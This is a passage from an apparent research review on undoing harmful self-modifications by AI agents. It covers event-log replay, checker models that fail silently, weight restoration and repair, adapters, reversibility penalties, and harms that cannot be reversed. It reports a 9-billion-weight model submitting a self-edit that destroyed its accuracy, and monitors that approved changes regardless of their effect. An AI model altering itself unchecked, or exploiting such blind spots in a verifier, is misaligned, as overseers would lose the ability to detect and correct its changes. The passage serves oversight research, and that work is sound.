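*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, a system that computes the agent's whole state from a log of events that the software can only add to. A change to the agent's own rules is one of these events, so a reader can see when it happened and rebuild the state from before it. The log also stores every response from a language model, so the system can replay a run without calling the model again. To try a new rule at step 150 of a 200-step run, a developer can branch the run there, run only the steps from 150 onward, and compare the result with the original.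 The comparison could show whether the old version would have done better. Nakajima proposes this use for self-improving agents but has not tested it.

Checking only whether a change helps with the fault it targets misses many bad changes. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026), an external program replayed earlier cases before letting an agent keep a change. Of the 383 changes it rejected on this evidence, 211 had made progress on the original fault but worsened other, protected behaviour. Each round of checking covered at most two protected cases, so it may have missed further damage.

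The checker itself can fail without anyone noticing. In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) examined a language model that their company's platform used to rate training data. The model was instructed to mark down unbalanced data, but in 9 of 37 configurations it gave the same score at every level of imbalance, with no error message. They propose letting a change go live without human approval only if the old version still exists and somebody has measured how well the checker agrees with a trusted one. They measure agreement with a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a checker that approves everything. Both conditions are needed because q depends on detection and restoration, and neither can make up for a lack of the other.

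Few systems offer any form of rollback. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. Only 27 provided rollback, while 269 dealt with retrieving stored information. None of the 435 reported how often recovery succeeded after corruption or what resources it required. The counts are rough, but the reviewers searched specifically for work on rollback, so an incomplete search is unlikely to fully explain the shortage. Experiments with EvoUndo, published later, supply some of these measurements.

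### Restoring model weights

The weights of a neural network are harder to repair than a settings file, because each one can affect many behaviours. Konduru (2026), in *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, compared two ways of changing small language models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights. One altered the weights directly. The other left them alone and attached an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a developer can remove. Konduru measured recovery as

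1 − (difference from the original after rollback) / (difference before rollback),

where the difference is between the probabilities that the models assign to possible outputs. Removing the adapter gave a score of 1, to within rounding error. After direct changes, with no saved copy of the original weights, the score was 0. A score of exactly 0 means that the attempted resets recovered nothing, so the experiment is good evidence for using adapters but weak evidence about what a better repair could achieve.

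In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) tested a better repair. They copied a 27-billion-weight model and overwrote eight rows of one matrix in the copy with noise, which reduced its accuracy on maths problems from 58.5% to zero. They then asked the undamaged model to fix the copy, without letting it read the original weights or telling it where the damage was. The model found a matrix containing a weight 1,397 times the typical size, and capped the extreme values there and in 19 other matrices. Accuracy rose to 33.0%. Applying only the change to the damaged matrix would have raised it to 55.0%. The repair recovered much of the model's behaviour, even though the new values in the damaged rows bore no relation to the original weights.

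Undoing a harmful self-modification would probably be harder. Here an intact model carried out the repair, and the damage was easy to spot because it consisted of a few enormous numbers. Ordinary training may change a model's goal without producing such obvious signs, and the only model available to make the repair may be the one whose goal has changed.

The same experiments show why keeping a copy matters. When a smaller, 9-billion-weight model edited itself, its accuracy fell from 47.5% to zero, and it submitted the edit anyway. The researchers lost nothing because each edit applied to a separate version and left the original weights unchanged. Storing the original costs little compared with training a replacement. At two bytes per weight, a 27-billion-weight model takes up 54 gigabytes.

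A developer may want to undo one change to the weights and keep later ones. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (2026) stores corrections to a model's knowledge in separate modules, each with a key. Deleting a key restores the model's original answer and leaves the other corrections in place. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) tries to remove chosen facts that a developer has already written into the weights themselves. This method relies on the edits remaining separable, which the paper hypothesizes only for a moderate number of edits. Both methods deal with facts, and neither paper shows that a developer could remove a goal in the same way.

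Restoring a saved copy or removing an adapter also doesn't undo what the changed model has already produced. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends tracing everything derived from a bad change, including summaries in memory and merged versions of the model. Recovery can cover only the derived items that somebody finds. If another agent has trained on the faulty model's output, restoring the first agent doesn't change the second.

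### An undo compared with a penalty

The learned reversibility penalty of Sorstkins and colleagues allows a direct comparison between discouraging irreversible actions and being able to undo them. Their program charges the agent for steps from which it seldom returns. It also has a rollback operation, which puts the agent back in its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected. They tested the two separately in a grid world with a cliff and in a simulated taxi service:

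| Agent | Reward, cliff | Falls per episode | Reward, taxi | Illegal actions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | −400 | 2.21 | −1,653 | 110 |
| Penalty only | −428 | 2.38 | −1,686 | 112 |
| Rollback only | −175 | 0.004 | −552 | 0.03 |
| Full system | −180 | 0.004 | −567 | 0.07 |

The penalty alone made the agent perform slightly worse in both worlds, and rollback produced all of the improvement. Sorstkins and colleagues think the penalty misleads the agent when moves often leave it where it was or send it back to the start. The comparison favours rollback because the simulator always restores the previous state perfectly, as if q were 1. The comparison also tests only this penalty, so it is weak evidence about relative reachability or attainable utility preservation.

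An undo should preserve what the agent learned from the change it reverses. If going back to the old planning module also erased the agent's memory of the trial, the agent would again believe that the odds were even, and would install the bad module a second time. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) restore an agent's environment and working context but keep a separate memory of lessons from the failed attempt. They leave out claims about the agent's current situation, such as its location or what it holds, because rollback can make these false. Their method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points on benchmarks of long tasks. With self-modification, somebody would also have to check the preserved memory, since a faulty module could have written false lessons into it.

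### What a backup cannot restore

Wang and Qi measured how much a change can do before anyone reverses it. They let a program rewrite the instructions of a customer-service agent for an airline, then restored the saved original. The agent's behaviour returned to normal, within the variation between identical runs. When they asked for a new rewrite to undo the change, instead of using the saved copy, the share of tasks with the same outcome as before was 16 percentage points lower than normal variation would explain. Before the restoration, though, the changed instructions had altered the outcomes of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, some for the better and some for the worse. With real customers, restoring the instructions would not have reversed those outcomes.

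How far an agent can undo an action depends on the action. *Revisable by Design* gives the example of a sent email, which an agent can correct with a second email but cannot take back. An agent can cancel a booked ticket for a fee, but it may have no remedy for a settled payment. Keeping an event log does not make such actions reversible. As Nakajima acknowledges, a tool that alters the outside world does so the first time it runs, and replaying the log reproduces only the record.

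If a bad planning module sends a private file to a stranger as soon as it runs, causing permanent harm H, the penalty for installing it rises from 1 − q to 1 − q + ½H. Even a perfect backup (q = 1) leaves a penalty of ½H. When H is above 1, this exceeds the 0.5 gained by installing the module early, so the agent should wait for an independent test if one is coming.

Changing a leaked password makes the old one useless, but no similar remedy exists for a leaked medical record. Harm can also spread when other agents react to a mistake. If an agent sends a mistaken order, the supplier's agent may buy materials and turn away other customers. Restoring the first agent's code reverses neither, and each needs its own remedy from people who may have no reason to cooperate.

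Restoring an old module also does not recover lost time. If a bad module runs for half of the second period before somebody restores the old one, the copy is worth 0.5 instead of 1. The loss of 2 in the first period remains in any case. *Revisable by Design* likewise treats the time and computation an agent has used as sunk costs.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends identifying a change's irreversible effects before enabling it, and placing stricter controls on those effects. For example, a designer could let the new module write messages during its trial but send them only after approval. This would prevent harm from disclosure if the approver caught every private file. It would also slow the agent down, and the designer would not learn how recipients would have responded to the messages that the approver held back.
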